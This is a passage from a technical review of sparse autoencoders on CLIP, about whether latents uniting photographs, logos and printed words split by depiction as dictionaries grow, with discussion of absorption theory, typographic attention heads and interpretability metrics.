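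The same holds in general for a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only with the parent. If their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to represent both, while one latent along their sum needs $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. If the SAE measures sparsity by the number of active latents instead, using the single latent reduces that number from two to one.

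Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption in artificial data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, each latent matched one feature exactly. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature kept its decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present, and the latent for the narrower feature pointed along the sum of both. The latents for the two features that remained independent did not change. In language models, absorption increased with dictionary size and with sparsity, whereas hedging decreases with dictionary size. A researcher therefore can't avoid both problems by choosing a different width, because broad latents tend to have other features mixed in when the dictionary is small and to miss some relevant inputs when it is large.

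Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a condition that covers these cases. His loss has the same form as the one in the example, with a learned bias added. He asks when a dictionary is a local optimum, so that no small change to the activations lowers the loss. For two latents that are both off on some inputs, the condition reduces to

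$$1-\cos\theta\;\le\;\frac{\max\{z_j : z_k=0\}}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, and the numerator is the highest activation of latent $j$ on any input where latent $k$ is off. If $j$ never fires without $k$, the right-hand side is zero. The condition then fails unless $\cos\theta=1$, meaning the two latents have the same direction.

If a broad latent $k$ is active whenever a narrow latent $j$ is, the SAE can reduce its total activation without changing the reconstruction. Wherever $j$ fires, it lowers the activation of $k$ by $\varepsilon z_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is small, and tilts the direction of $j$ towards that of $k$ to make up the difference. The total activation falls by about $\varepsilon(1-\cos\theta)z_j$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. Repeating this step leads to absorption. If $j$ also fires on inputs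 where $k$ is at zero, the step would require a negative activation there, which the SAE doesn't allow. The SAE could avoid this by raising $k$ on all inputs and cancelling the rise with the bias, but that would increase activation everywhere.

In Dorrell's example, a dictionary can't stably hold both a latent that fires on all dogs and one for labradors. Splitting removes the conflict by replacing the dog latent with one latent per breed. Absorption removes it by narrowing the dog latent to dogs that have no latent of their own. Either way, no two of the latents fire together. Hedging also follows from the same theory. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent must take in some of the labrador direction, however different the two directions are.

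For the 100 concepts, the condition fails for an offset specific to one concept but holds for an offset they all share. An offset latent for one brand's logos fires only when that brand's latent fires. The left-hand side is then 1 and the right-hand side is 0, so the condition fails and the arrangement with 400 latents is unstable as well as wasteful. A shared offset latent for photographs also fires on photographs of the other 99 concepts. It is on for a third of all inputs, so its highest activation is three times its average, and the condition holds because 1 is less than 3. Making the small adjustment, which would tilt the photograph latent towards one brand, would add that brand to every other photograph.

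The condition for all latents together is stricter. When the directions are perpendicular, it must be possible, for each latent, to re-weight the inputs on which it is off so that every other latent has the same average activation as over all inputs. For example, when the photograph latent is off, either the logo latent or the word latent is on, so their shares add up to 1 however those inputs are weighted. Over all inputs, each has a share of one third, so their shares add up to two thirds. The totals can't match unless some inputs have none of the three offsets. Dorrell proves that, in general, mutually exclusive categories with perpendicular directions meet the condition only if all of them are sometimes off together. The concept latents likewise meet it only if some images show none of the 100 concepts.

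If every image does have one of the three offsets, the bias can absorb the average offset, and the three offset latents can point away from that average, at 120 degrees to each other. With $\cos\theta=-0.5$, Dorrell's sum for exclusive categories is $2\times\tfrac13\times1.5=1$, exactly what the condition requires. The same shift works for the concept latents. Common offsets can therefore meet the condition, and a shared concept latent can coexist with latents for depiction. This only makes the arrangement a possible stopping point for training. In the example, 300 dedicated latents would still have a lower loss.

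Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small. On text like the training data, he found no violations in 14 million pairs from the roughly 3,700 latents that were active often enough to measure. He also found none in a selection of sets of up to 100 latents. The pairwise test is easy to pass, since a single token on which the narrow latent fires alone can be enough. But when he applied the SAE to other layers, 22 pairs failed two layers away and 146 failed four layers earlier. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French words in English text fired so widely that ordinary grammar latents became nested inside it.

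That last result is another reason to include images without the concept in a test set. If every test image shows a car, a general car latent fires on all of them, so a logo latent will appear nested inside it even if the SAE's training images contain no such nesting.

The theory also has limits. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so an arrangement that meets them may still be unstable. He assumes that each input gets the best possible activations, but an ordinary SAE has to compute them with one matrix and a ReLU. TopK SAEs have a different loss, and all the tests on real networks used a language model.

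### One latent per ray

If a dictionary has spare latents, any input that activates two latents can instead have its own, pointing straight at it. This keeps the reconstruction just as good and lowers the total activation. Dorrell builds on an older result in dictionary learning to show that, with no limit on size, one latent per data point is among the best solutions. Fewer are often enough, because inputs on the same ray from the bias differ only in strength and can share a latent, while inputs within a distance $\lambda$ of the bias need none. In one demonstration, he trained 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm.

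A further latent could lower the loss if and only if, for at least one input, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction is longer than $\lambda$. This rule also holds for the worked example, which has no bias. The dedicated latents leave a difference of exactly $\lambda = 0.05$, so no further latent could lower their loss. The concept and offset latents leave $0.05\sqrt{2}=0.071$, and the merged latent leaves 0.41. The merged latent's difference would exceed $\lambda$ at any value of $\lambda$, because the latent falls short by $\lambda$ along its own direction and also misses part of the offset.

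The example has 300 rays because it assumes that all photographs of a concept produce the same activation. Actual photographs of a car differ in angle, lighting and background, so few of them lie on one ray. A split by depiction would therefore be only a stage on the way to far narrower latents. This makes more precise the remark by Gao and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary can break up any structure. Practical SAEs are far smaller than this limit requires.

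### Depictions without clear borders

In the example, photographs, logos and words are three separate points. Real depictions can vary gradually, from a photograph of an animal through a detailed painting, a cartoon and a flat icon to a logo. If the activations also change gradually along this range, they form a curve with no natural place for the SAE to divide it.

Michaud and colleagues studied this situation by training SAEs on artificial data consisting of points from a circle. The loss kept falling slowly as they added latents, and each latent fired on a shorter arc. When the loss on a common feature falls slowly but steadily, adding latents to it can reduce the total loss more than representing rarer features. In their allocation model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a continuous feature with $n$ latents is proportional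 to $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, latents accumulate on the common continuous features. In a simulation with one such feature, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

In the worked example, the photograph and logo activations have a cosine similarity of $1/1.25=0.8$, an angle of 37 degrees. Suppose that all the intermediate styles are spread evenly over this arc, with activations of equal length. The average squared error due to the angle is then about 0.042 if one latent covers the arc, 0.011 with two latents and 0.003 with four. As dictionaries grow, they would first have one latent for photographs and one for drawn images, and later perhaps one each for photographs, paintings, cartoons and icons. Each border would depend on the number of latents and on how many images of each style the training set had. The split would follow a real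 difference in the activations, but the model would have no fixed number of depiction types. Printed words are probably different, because no obvious series of pictures leads from a photograph of a car to its name in letters. The border between word and photograph could therefore be more stable than the one between photograph and drawing.

A strong reservation about this account is that the circle has a fixed radius, while features in networks usually vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues used points whose length ranged from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. These latents served as axes for the space, one in each direction, rather than dividing it into narrow sections. If depictions worked the same way, one latent would represent the concept and others the style, so the broad latent would survive.

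This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result, since points of different length on one ray can still share a latent. The encoder probably explains the difference. A ReLU latent fires on everything beyond a flat boundary. On a circle, this boundary can cut off a narrow arc, but if lengths vary, a latent that barely fires on a point of length 0.5 will also fire on an arc of about 150 degrees at length 2. An ordinary SAE therefore can't select a narrow cone this way, although the ideal encoder in Dorrell's theory can. When depictions are distinct, the encoder can instead give negative weights to the directions of the other depictions. Gradual changes of style should thus be harder to divide than the three separate depictions in the example, at least when the strength of the concept varies from image to image.

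Michaud and colleagues don't settle which case is usual in trained networks. They looked for crowded decoder directions, which a finely divided curve would produce. In SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, few live latents had near-identical neighbours. In an SAE with 7,680 latents for the image classifier Inception v1, a meaningful fraction had a neighbour with very high cosine similarity. That SAE may have been dividing continuous visual features, but they point out that it may instead have learned some latents twice.

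## How CLIP itself arranges words, drawings and photographs

In the worked example, the best dictionary depended on the length of the depiction offsets and on how much of each offset was common to many concepts. The example used invented values for both, but a trained CLIP model has real ones, and researchers can look for them without training SAEs of several sizes. The experiments so far use printed words or drawing styles, and none isolates logos.

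### Printed words in the image encoder

If CLIP's image encoder represents a printed word by the thing it names, a photograph of a playground should resemble an image of the word "playground" more than images of other words. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tested this using only the image encoder in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*. They rendered class names as images and found the one most similar to each photograph. This image showed the correct name for 15.6% of photographs from 365 kinds of scene and 10.6% from 1,000 kinds of object, compared with about 0.3% and 0.1% for guessing. When they entered the class names as text into the text encoder instead, accuracy was 37% and 57%.

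The image of a word does overlap with photographs of what it names, but only weakly. This is probably because the image has only a small component for the word's meaning, or because something else specific to that word, such as its spelling, outweighs the meaning. The look of black letters on white can't explain much of the weakness, because a component that all word images share adds about the same amount to every candidate's score and hardly changes the ranking.

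CLIP represents spelling. Materzyńska and colleagues rendered 20,000 random letter strings as images and had the full model pick the matching typed string for each. It was right for 62%, compared with 76% for real words. The random strings have no meaning, so the image encoder must retain information about the letters themselves.

They then searched for the directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional embedding that encode written text. They trained one projection to keep this information and discard information about objects, and another to do the reverse. The reading projection worked best with 64 dimensions, and the object projection used 256. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. For the last two rows, the candidates were about 20,000 strings that had not appeared in training.

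| | Original embedding | Projection for reading | Projection for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to class name | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Photograph with another word printed on it, to class name | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Image of a real word to typed word | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Image of a nonsense string to typed string | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |

Because the projections work on new words, the directions for spelling must be largely common to all words, although each word has its own position within them. If the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog shared a large component, a projection that keeps most of object recognition should still match many printed words to their typed forms. The one tested matched only 1.4% (last column). However, this projection was trained to ignore writing, and most of the test words don't name objects in the training photographs. The result shows that a linear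 map can separate object recognition from reading, but not that CLIP itself keeps them apart.

### Where reading arises

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, measured how object recognition and reading develop across the layers of five CLIP models of different sizes. They took photographs from 100 classes and printed the name of a wrong class on each. At every layer, they trained one linear classifier to predict the object and another to predict the printed label, both from the class token, which represents the whole image. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the printed label stayed low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the final layer in all five models.

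The information reaches the class token through attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the image. Hufe and colleagues scored each head by how much of the class token's attention to the image fell on the printed text. In the smallest model, only heads in the second half had very high scores, and the classifier's accuracy began to climb after those heads. The researchers then stopped the highest-scoring heads from writing to the class token, as long as this improved accuracy on photographs with misleading labels and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than one percentage point. This affected between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in each model (8 of 144 in the smallest). Accuracy on the photographs with misleading labels rose by 17 to 22 points.

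The procedure reduced CLIP's ability to read printed words but did not eliminate it. When the smallest model had to choose the printed word from a short list, its accuracy fell from about 56% to 25%. Heads that the procedure left alone must account for the remaining ability.

The 99% figure shows that a linear classifier can identify the printed label from the class token. It doesn't show that the printed word "banana" and a photograph of a banana share a direction, because the two classifiers were separate and spelling alone is enough to tell 100 words apart. The figure also doesn't cover the patch tokens. The heads take the word from those tokens, so an SAE trained on them might find latents for words in earlier layers.

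Hufe and colleagues also tested whether the mere presence of writing can be detected. A linear classifier perfectly separated the photographs with added labels from the originals, but it classed many originals with real signs or watermarks as free of text because it had learned the look of the inserted labels. A general offset for "this image contains writing" may exist, but this classifier did not learn it.

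CLIP also seems to process words and objects in different attention heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a transcoder on each attention block in the last fifth of the layers of five CLIP models. Transcoders are sparse dictionaries that resemble SAEs but predict a component's output further along the network instead of reconstructing their own input. Each head had its own encoder, so every latent belonged to one head, and a shared decoder predicted the output of the whole block.

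For each latent, Liu and colleagues measured how similar its activating images were to each other and how much of its activation came from image patches with printed text. The latents formed two groups. Some responded to a kind of object, such as mallards or film cameras, and had similar activating images. Others responded to writing on otherwise unrelated images, with the activation coming from the letters. Liu and colleagues report that individual heads were overwhelmingly of one kind or the other, although they left intermediate heads unassigned.

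The group for writing seems to reflect spelling more than meaning. One latent responded to the similar names "Tamron" and "Tabor". When the researchers replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads by their response to text hardly changed in the smallest model (a rank correlation of 0.98) and changed moderately in a larger one (0.79). The heads therefore detect the form of writing, whether or not it is readable. Individual latents can be more selective. In a test on images that each carried one of 100 words, 69% of the text latents in one late layer of the smallest model had the same word on at least five of the ten images that activated them most.

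The dictionary's design favours the apparent split by depiction inside the model, because each latent can cover only one head. If one head supplies the word and another the photograph, no latent can unite them. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary, undivided dictionary with the same number of latents. Its latents mixed the heads almost at random, with the strongest head supplying 10% to 14% of a latent's energy where chance would give 6% to 8%. A latent that mixes heads could cover both words and photographs, though it need not. The evidence for two groups also relies on strongly activating images, so it would miss a word latent's weak response to photographs. Two heads can also write along the same direction. Comparing the decoder directions of word latents and object latents would reveal this, since they all lie in the space of the block's output.

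There is better evidence that the heads themselves differ. When Liu and colleagues redirected the attention of the selected heads away from the image patches, average accuracy on photographs with misleading text rose from 57.7% to 75.3%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell by one point. Doing the same to equally many randomly chosen heads had inconsistent effects, averaging from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, depending on the model. The same group (Liu, Ye and colleagues) had already found such heads without a trained dictionary in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026). They drew random directions in each head's output space and calculated which image patches contributed to them. Some heads gave disproportionate weight to written words, so the specialisation isn't a product of dictionary training.

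### Drawings and photographs

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues studied drawings by training their own CLIP models, so that they could control the styles in each model's training data. They used DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (very simple doodles). They set aside 15 classes in one style as the test. One model trained almost entirely on photographs. Another also trained on every other style except the one in the test. A third trained on the test style as well, but without the 15 test classes. The amount of training data stayed about the same across models.

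They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on the models' final image embeddings. For each test class, they took the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most important latents in one style and calculated the overlap with those in another style. Training on the other drawn styles, with none of the test style, raised the overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches, compared with training on photographs. When the training data also included other classes in the test style, the increases were 6.9 and 3.4 points. Accuracy improved too. Without any images in the test style, it rose from 39.6% to 46.1% for clipart and from 48.3% to 51.2% for sketches.

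The SAE's size was the same throughout, so the increase in sharing reflects a change in the model. Each overlap compares two styles within one SAE, so differences between SAE seeds affect the increase less than they would affect a comparison across dictionaries. But Kempf and colleagues report only the increase in overlap, not its level, and a latent shared in a dictionary of 4,096 might still split in one of 16,000. The general image collection used to train these models, about 10 million image-text pairs, already contained many sketches and clipart images, which probably made the increase smaller.

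Doodles behaved differently. A model trained on doodles of 330 classes classified doodles of those classes with 50.7% accuracy, but reached only 1.7% on doodles of the other 15, although it had seen those classes in other styles. Half of its training captions for DomainNet images named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", and its embeddings of doodles lay apart from those of other images. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the captions were the cause, so they trained a model whose DomainNet captions replaced style names with general terms such as "image" or "picture". This brought the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on doodles of the 15 classes fell to 0.7%.

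To see why, they looked at the layers before the final embedding. For each class and style, they estimated every neuron's effect on the class score, kept the top 10% in each layer, and linked each of these to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. They then compared the resulting graphs across styles, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Doodles were the least similar to the other styles, with an average score of 0.218, compared with 0.246 for infographics, 0.273 for both photographs and sketches, and 0.281 for clipart. The order is more informative than the values, because the differences are small and the scale has no obvious meaning. Doodles also shared the fewest important neurons with other styles.

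A third measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how two styles arrange the classes, for example whether both place lions near tigers and far from tractors. Doodles again scored lowest in the intermediate layers. The calculation first subtracts each style's average, so an offset that moved all doodles by the same vector would not lower the score. The difference between doodles and other images must therefore vary from class to class, although Kempf and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves.

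Their models were trained on far less data than the original CLIP, and a model that has seen many more doodles might treat them as it treats sketches. The experiment still shows that two depictions can end up close together in the final embedding after mostly separate processing. An SAE trained on the final embedding might therefore find one latent for both depictions, even if an SAE trained a few layers earlier finds two.

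### The size and direction of the offsets

None of these studies measured an offset in the units of the worked example. For printed words, a rough figure follows from the cosine similarity of 0.98 that Goh and colleagues found between images of different words. Suppose each image is the sum of a common vector of length $a$ and a perpendicular part of length 1 that is specific to the word. Then

$$\frac{a^2}{1+a^2}=0.98,\qquad a=7$$

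The common part would be seven times as long as the spelling and meaning parts together. This overstates the depiction offset, partly because all the words were black on white. Some of the common part may also occur in every image, and the SAE's learned bias can account for that. Even so, the offset of 0.5 in the worked example is probably too small for words.

Most of this large offset is common to many concepts, which favours a shared concept latent plus a general latent for print. It is less clear how a dictionary would represent spelling. The letters of "Renault" occur with only one concept, which favours a dedicated latent for the printed name. If CLIP builds spellings from parts that many words share, general latents for letters or letter groups could represent them instead. Some sharing seems likely because the reading projection has only 64 dimensions for thousands of words, but the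 latents for individual words in the late heads suggest that CLIP also has word-specific directions.

*StyleComposer* (2026), a paper on image generation, has the nearest direct measurement for changes of style. It describes how edits to a scene's colour or texture moved its CLIP embedding. The directions of these moves had an average cosine similarity between different scenes of 0.24 for colour and 0.37 for texture, where 1 would mean a fully common direction. In the worked example, this would make 24% or 37% of the offset's squared length common. If the offset's length stays at 0.5, splitting a concept into dedicated latents would save 0.140 per image for colour and 0.124 for texture, compared with 0.036 for fully common offsets and 0.159 for fully specific ones. If drawings behave like these edits, the pressure to split by depiction is strong. But recolouring a photograph doesn't change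 its medium, and turning it into a sketch may move the embedding in a more regular way.

In other work on style transfer, *AIComposer* (2025) reports that a linear operation can separate style from content in CLIP's image features, while *SCFlow* (2025) reports that content and style clusters overlap heavily in the original embeddings. These findings are compatible because distances in the full space combine all directions, while a linear map can select a few of them. *SCAdapter* (2025) removes style by averaging the CLIP vectors of the same content in many styles. Its success isn't evidence that concepts share the same style offsets, because averaging would work about as well if each concept had its own.

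How CLIP arranges words and photographs also changes with depth. In the first half of the network, the class token contains little information about which word is printed, so a latent there can hardly unite the word with the photograph. In the later layers, a few attention heads add information about the word, and these are mostly different from the heads that add information about the object. The two must overlap somewhat in the final embedding, because a photograph of a pizza and the printed word "pizza" both raise the score of the caption "pizza". That score is a cosine, so both must add a component along the caption's vector. The size of this component is unknown, but photographs and word images match poorly, which suggests that it is a small part of a printed word's vector. A latent that unites word and photograph is therefore most likely to appear in an SAE trained near the output,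 and its absence at an earlier layer would not show that a larger dictionary had split it.

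## What SAEs of different sizes have shown in vision models

A short literature search in October 2026 found no study that tracks a latent uniting a word, a logo and a photograph across SAEs of several sizes. Researchers have reported such latents, or similar ones, in dictionaries of a single size. Others have trained SAEs of several sizes on image models, but they scored whole dictionaries on reconstruction, on how similar the images that activate each latent look, or on how well latents match labels for objects and their parts.

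### United latents at a single size

The clearest example comes from a model without an SAE. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed CLIP's training to make its output sparse. They widened each encoder's final projection, from 768 numbers to 55,296 in their large models, and added a ReLU, but kept the same contrastive loss. In the sparser of the two large models, an input activates about 0.5% of the output units, so one can read each unit much like an SAE latent.

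Qin and colleagues searched 80,000 web images and 98,619 English words for those that activated each unit most. The top images for a "dog" unit included realistic photographs, abstract logos and printed text, as did those for a "cat" unit.

A dictionary of 55,000 units can therefore still unite a word, a logo and a photograph. This is weaker evidence about SAEs of that size, because Sparse CLIP has no decoder and isn't trained to reconstruct anything. Unlike the SAE loss in the worked example, its loss doesn't penalise a merged unit for leaving out the form of depiction. The unit's top images also don't show how many dog logos or printed dog names it misses.

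Qin and colleagues varied the output width in small trials with 15 million image-text pairs. Accuracy rose with width, while the number of active units levelled off. They did not trace individual units from one width to the next. Each width also required training a new CLIP model, so a split would have been a change in the model itself, whereas changing the size of an SAE changes only the description of a fixed model.

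Copies of the model saved after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training show how individual units changed. One unit responded first to red fruits and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to both the hips and the dog rose, the plant that bears them. Another responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and then to the footballer David Beckham. At about the time it switched to Beckham, a different unit began responding to Gosling. These changes happened at a fixed width, so they are not splits. But they show that a concept can move from one unit to another, and a researcher who watched only the original unit would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the concept.

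Most units in Sparse CLIP already responded to both images and captions after 1% of training. This counts against the idea that the model first forms separate units for images and captions and later merges them, but it is only indirect evidence about different depictions within images.

Hugo Fry's *Towards Multimodal Interpretability* (2024) was an early attempt to find sparse features in vision transformers with ordinary SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the patch vectors of a CLIP image encoder. One latent fired on car accidents, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal. Another fired on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. A flag is a designed emblem,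 so the Brazil latent combines something like a logo with photographs of places, though none of these examples includes printed words.

Stevens and colleagues looked for the same concepts in an SAE for DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. The latent closest to "crash" did not fire reliably on the same images. The latent closest to "Brazil" did fire on Brazilian images, but it fired most strongly on images of lamps. Two hand-picked concepts are a small sample, but the contrast with CLIP is what one would expect if captions cause CLIP to group different depictions of a concept.

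The training images affect what these sightings can show. Sparse CLIP learned from 2.2 billion image-text pairs from the web, and the logos and printed text among its top images come from the same collection. Stevens and colleagues trained their SAE on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million images, nearly all photographs, in 1,000 classes. A few classes, such as comic books, menus and street signs, contain print, and writing also appears on packaging and shop fronts, but images that show only a logo or a word are rare.

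Cartoons of crashes must also be very rare in ImageNet, so a larger SAE trained on the same images would probably not split the "crash" latent. The latent is better evidence about CLIP, because it was learned almost entirely from photographs but also fires on cartoons, which means CLIP's activations for the two overlap.

### Series that measure reconstruction or similarity

Many studies of CLIP use one dictionary per model. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), for instance, uses a dictionary of 24,576 latents for one CLIP encoder and one of 32,768 for each of two larger encoders, so comparing the dictionaries would mix the effect of dictionary size with that of the model.

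The closest series in a model that accepts both text and images comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained on text only, yet some latents also fired on images. One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. In their example of splitting, a latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE has two counterparts in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

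That example concerns text and does not show whether the narrower latents still fire on pictures of the city. The written name also enters Claude as text, not as part of an image. A latent for images does not help an SAE reconstruct text, so if the SAE is trained only on text, a latent that covers the name and the photograph cannot split into one for each, however large the dictionary. It could only split into latents for different texts, each of which might or might not fire on photographs.

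Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, trained SAEs with expansion factors (latents per activation dimension) of 8, 16 and 32 on a network that outlines tumours in brain scans. They describe the smallest SAE's latents as broader and say that larger SAEs encourage splitting but have many more latents that never fire. They chose an expansion factor of 16, which gave several latents for each type of tumour. These latents differed in where the tumour was, how large it was and how sharply defined it was.

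The comparison used reconstruction error, explained variance and the share of dead latents, each calculated over a whole dictionary. These would be much the same whether latents had split by content, by depiction or in some other way. Brain scans also depict a tumour in only one way, with no logo or printed name, so no measure could have shown a split by depiction in this series.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained the largest series of SAEs for CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They used ImageNet to train SAEs with expansion factors of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 at five points in a CLIP image encoder. They kept sparsity at about 20 active latents per image, which removes one of the confounders described earlier, and scored every latent with their own measure, the monosemanticity score.

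The score is high when the images that activate a latent resemble each other. Let $\tilde a_n$ be the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by the product of the two activations:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

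The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that divisor, a latent that fires on few images could never score close to 1. Some of the reported scores are 1.00, so the scores must be weighted averages.

This score rises when a united latent splits by depiction. For example, the latent for French cars might fire equally strongly on its 90 photographs, 80 logos and 70 words, with a similarity of 0.6 between two images of the same depiction and 0.1 between two of different depictions (both values are invented). A third of the pairs share a depiction, so the latent scores 0.27. If it splits cleanly by depiction, each of the three new latents scores 0.60. If it splits cleanly by content, the Renault and Citroën latents each score 0.27, or slightly more if the images of one maker resemble each other. A researcher who chose the dictionary with the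 highest scores would therefore choose the one that had lost the united latent.

A latent can also score high while firing on more than one kind of depiction. If it fires on 100 photographs and, at a fifth of the strength, on 100 words, the words get little weight in the score, which is 0.46.

Using DINOv2 probably makes the bias stronger. DINOv2 learned without captions, and its SAE failed to unite crashes or Brazilian images, which suggests that the model places different depictions of the same thing far apart. Pach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the scoring with a small CLIP model instead. But Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP also matches photographs poorly with images of the words that name them, so switching to CLIP would not remove the bias.

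Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgments. They showed 71 participants the top 16 images of two units at a time, 1,000 pairs in all, and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority answer agreed with the score in 79% of cases. The question combines two criteria, visual similarity and a shared subject. They give the same answer when both sets are animal photographs, but they conflict when a set contains a photograph, a logo and a printed name, because those images have the same subject but don't look alike.

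The table gives their results for the simpler of two SAE types at CLIP's final output. The last column is a rough calculation from the average number of active latents and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, assuming every latent is in use.

| Expansion factor | Latents | Highest score | Average score | Images per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 650 |
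| 4 | 3,072 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 320 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 160 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 80 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 23 |

The highest score rises with dictionary size, but it is a poor guide to how typical latents change. The largest dictionary has 64 times as many chances to produce a high score as the smallest, and its latents fire on far fewer images. A latent that fires on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. The average score rises and then falls, so it doesn't show a general move towards latents with more uniform images. This isn't evidence against splitting by depiction, because an SAE trained on ImageNet would have had very few latents that unite a word, a logo and a photograph.

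Pach and colleagues also checked another SAE, with 12,288 latents, for duplicates. Of about 75 million pairs of latents, some 16,000 had any of their top 16 images in common, and only 20 shared at least 11. Near-copies are therefore rare at that size. The check can't show whether a concept has split into separate latents for different kinds of depiction, because a latent for photographs of a car and one for its logo would share no top images, just like two unrelated latents.

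The score may also be a poor summary of a whole dictionary. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) averaged it over all latents and found that it barely distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one or from random activations. They acknowledge that the score was not designed for that purpose, but Pach and colleagues also use averages when they compare dictionary sizes.

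Qin and colleagues evaluated Sparse CLIP with a similar measure called clarity, which averages the similarity of all images that activate a unit and weights weak and strong activations equally. Their sparser model scored higher on web images, 0.557 against 0.542. The "dog" unit would lower the model's score because it responds to photographs, logos and printed text.

### Series that use labels

Labels can reveal what a latent's images have in common even when they look different. Pach and colleagues used iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs sorted by biological classification, to study a single SAE with 1,536 latents trained in five nested groups (Matryoshka training). For each latent, they took the top 16 images and calculated the average depth in the classification of the most specific group that two of the species share. The average depth was 3.33 for the first three latents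 and 2.92 for the next group, then rose to 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06 in the remaining three groups. Later latents were thus somewhat more specialised, although the first average is unreliable because it covers only three latents.

This measures specialisation by content within one dictionary. A photograph, a drawing and the printed name of a fox all have the same place in the classification, so splitting a latent into one for each would leave the depth unchanged. The test would be far more useful if each image also had a label for how it shows its subject, such as photograph, drawing or printed word. A split by content would then increase only the depth, while a split by depiction would change only the mix of these labels.

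Klotz and colleagues provide the closest thing to a series of differently sized SAEs trained on labelled images. They trained four types of SAE on the output of CLIP and of DINOv2, each in sizes of 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. They trained one set on bird photographs labelled with attributes such as breast pattern, and another on everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

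For each label, they found the latent with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They then built a group of up to three latents, adding at each step the one that best covered the images the group still missed. The group counted as active if any of its latents fired. A larger dictionary produces more matches by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE.

On CLIP, groups beat single latents for all four types of SAE. In one type, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, the best single latent for a bird attribute slowly became a worse match as the dictionary grew, while groups became a better match from 256 latents upwards. Splitting could explain this, since each narrower latent would cover less of the attribute while the group covered it all. But groups can also do better by combining imperfect latents that did not split from the same latent,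 and Klotz and colleagues did not trace latents from one size to the next.

None of their labels describes how a subject is depicted, and both sets of training images are photographs. The method could detect a split by depiction if it were used with other kinds of images. In the car example, a single latent in the small SAE would match the label "French car" well, while the large SAE would need a group of three latents. The researcher would still have to test each latent in the group separately on photographs, logos and words, as with the classifiers of Chanin and colleagues.

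Their second test may be easier to adapt. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, while keeping its pose and background the same. In the everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object. They then checked whether the latents matched to that attribute or object switched on or off as they should. In TopK SAEs for the bird images, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. For the everyday scenes, the response declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four types. Evidently, a latent in a large dictionary can match a label without responding reliably when the labeled attribute or object changes.

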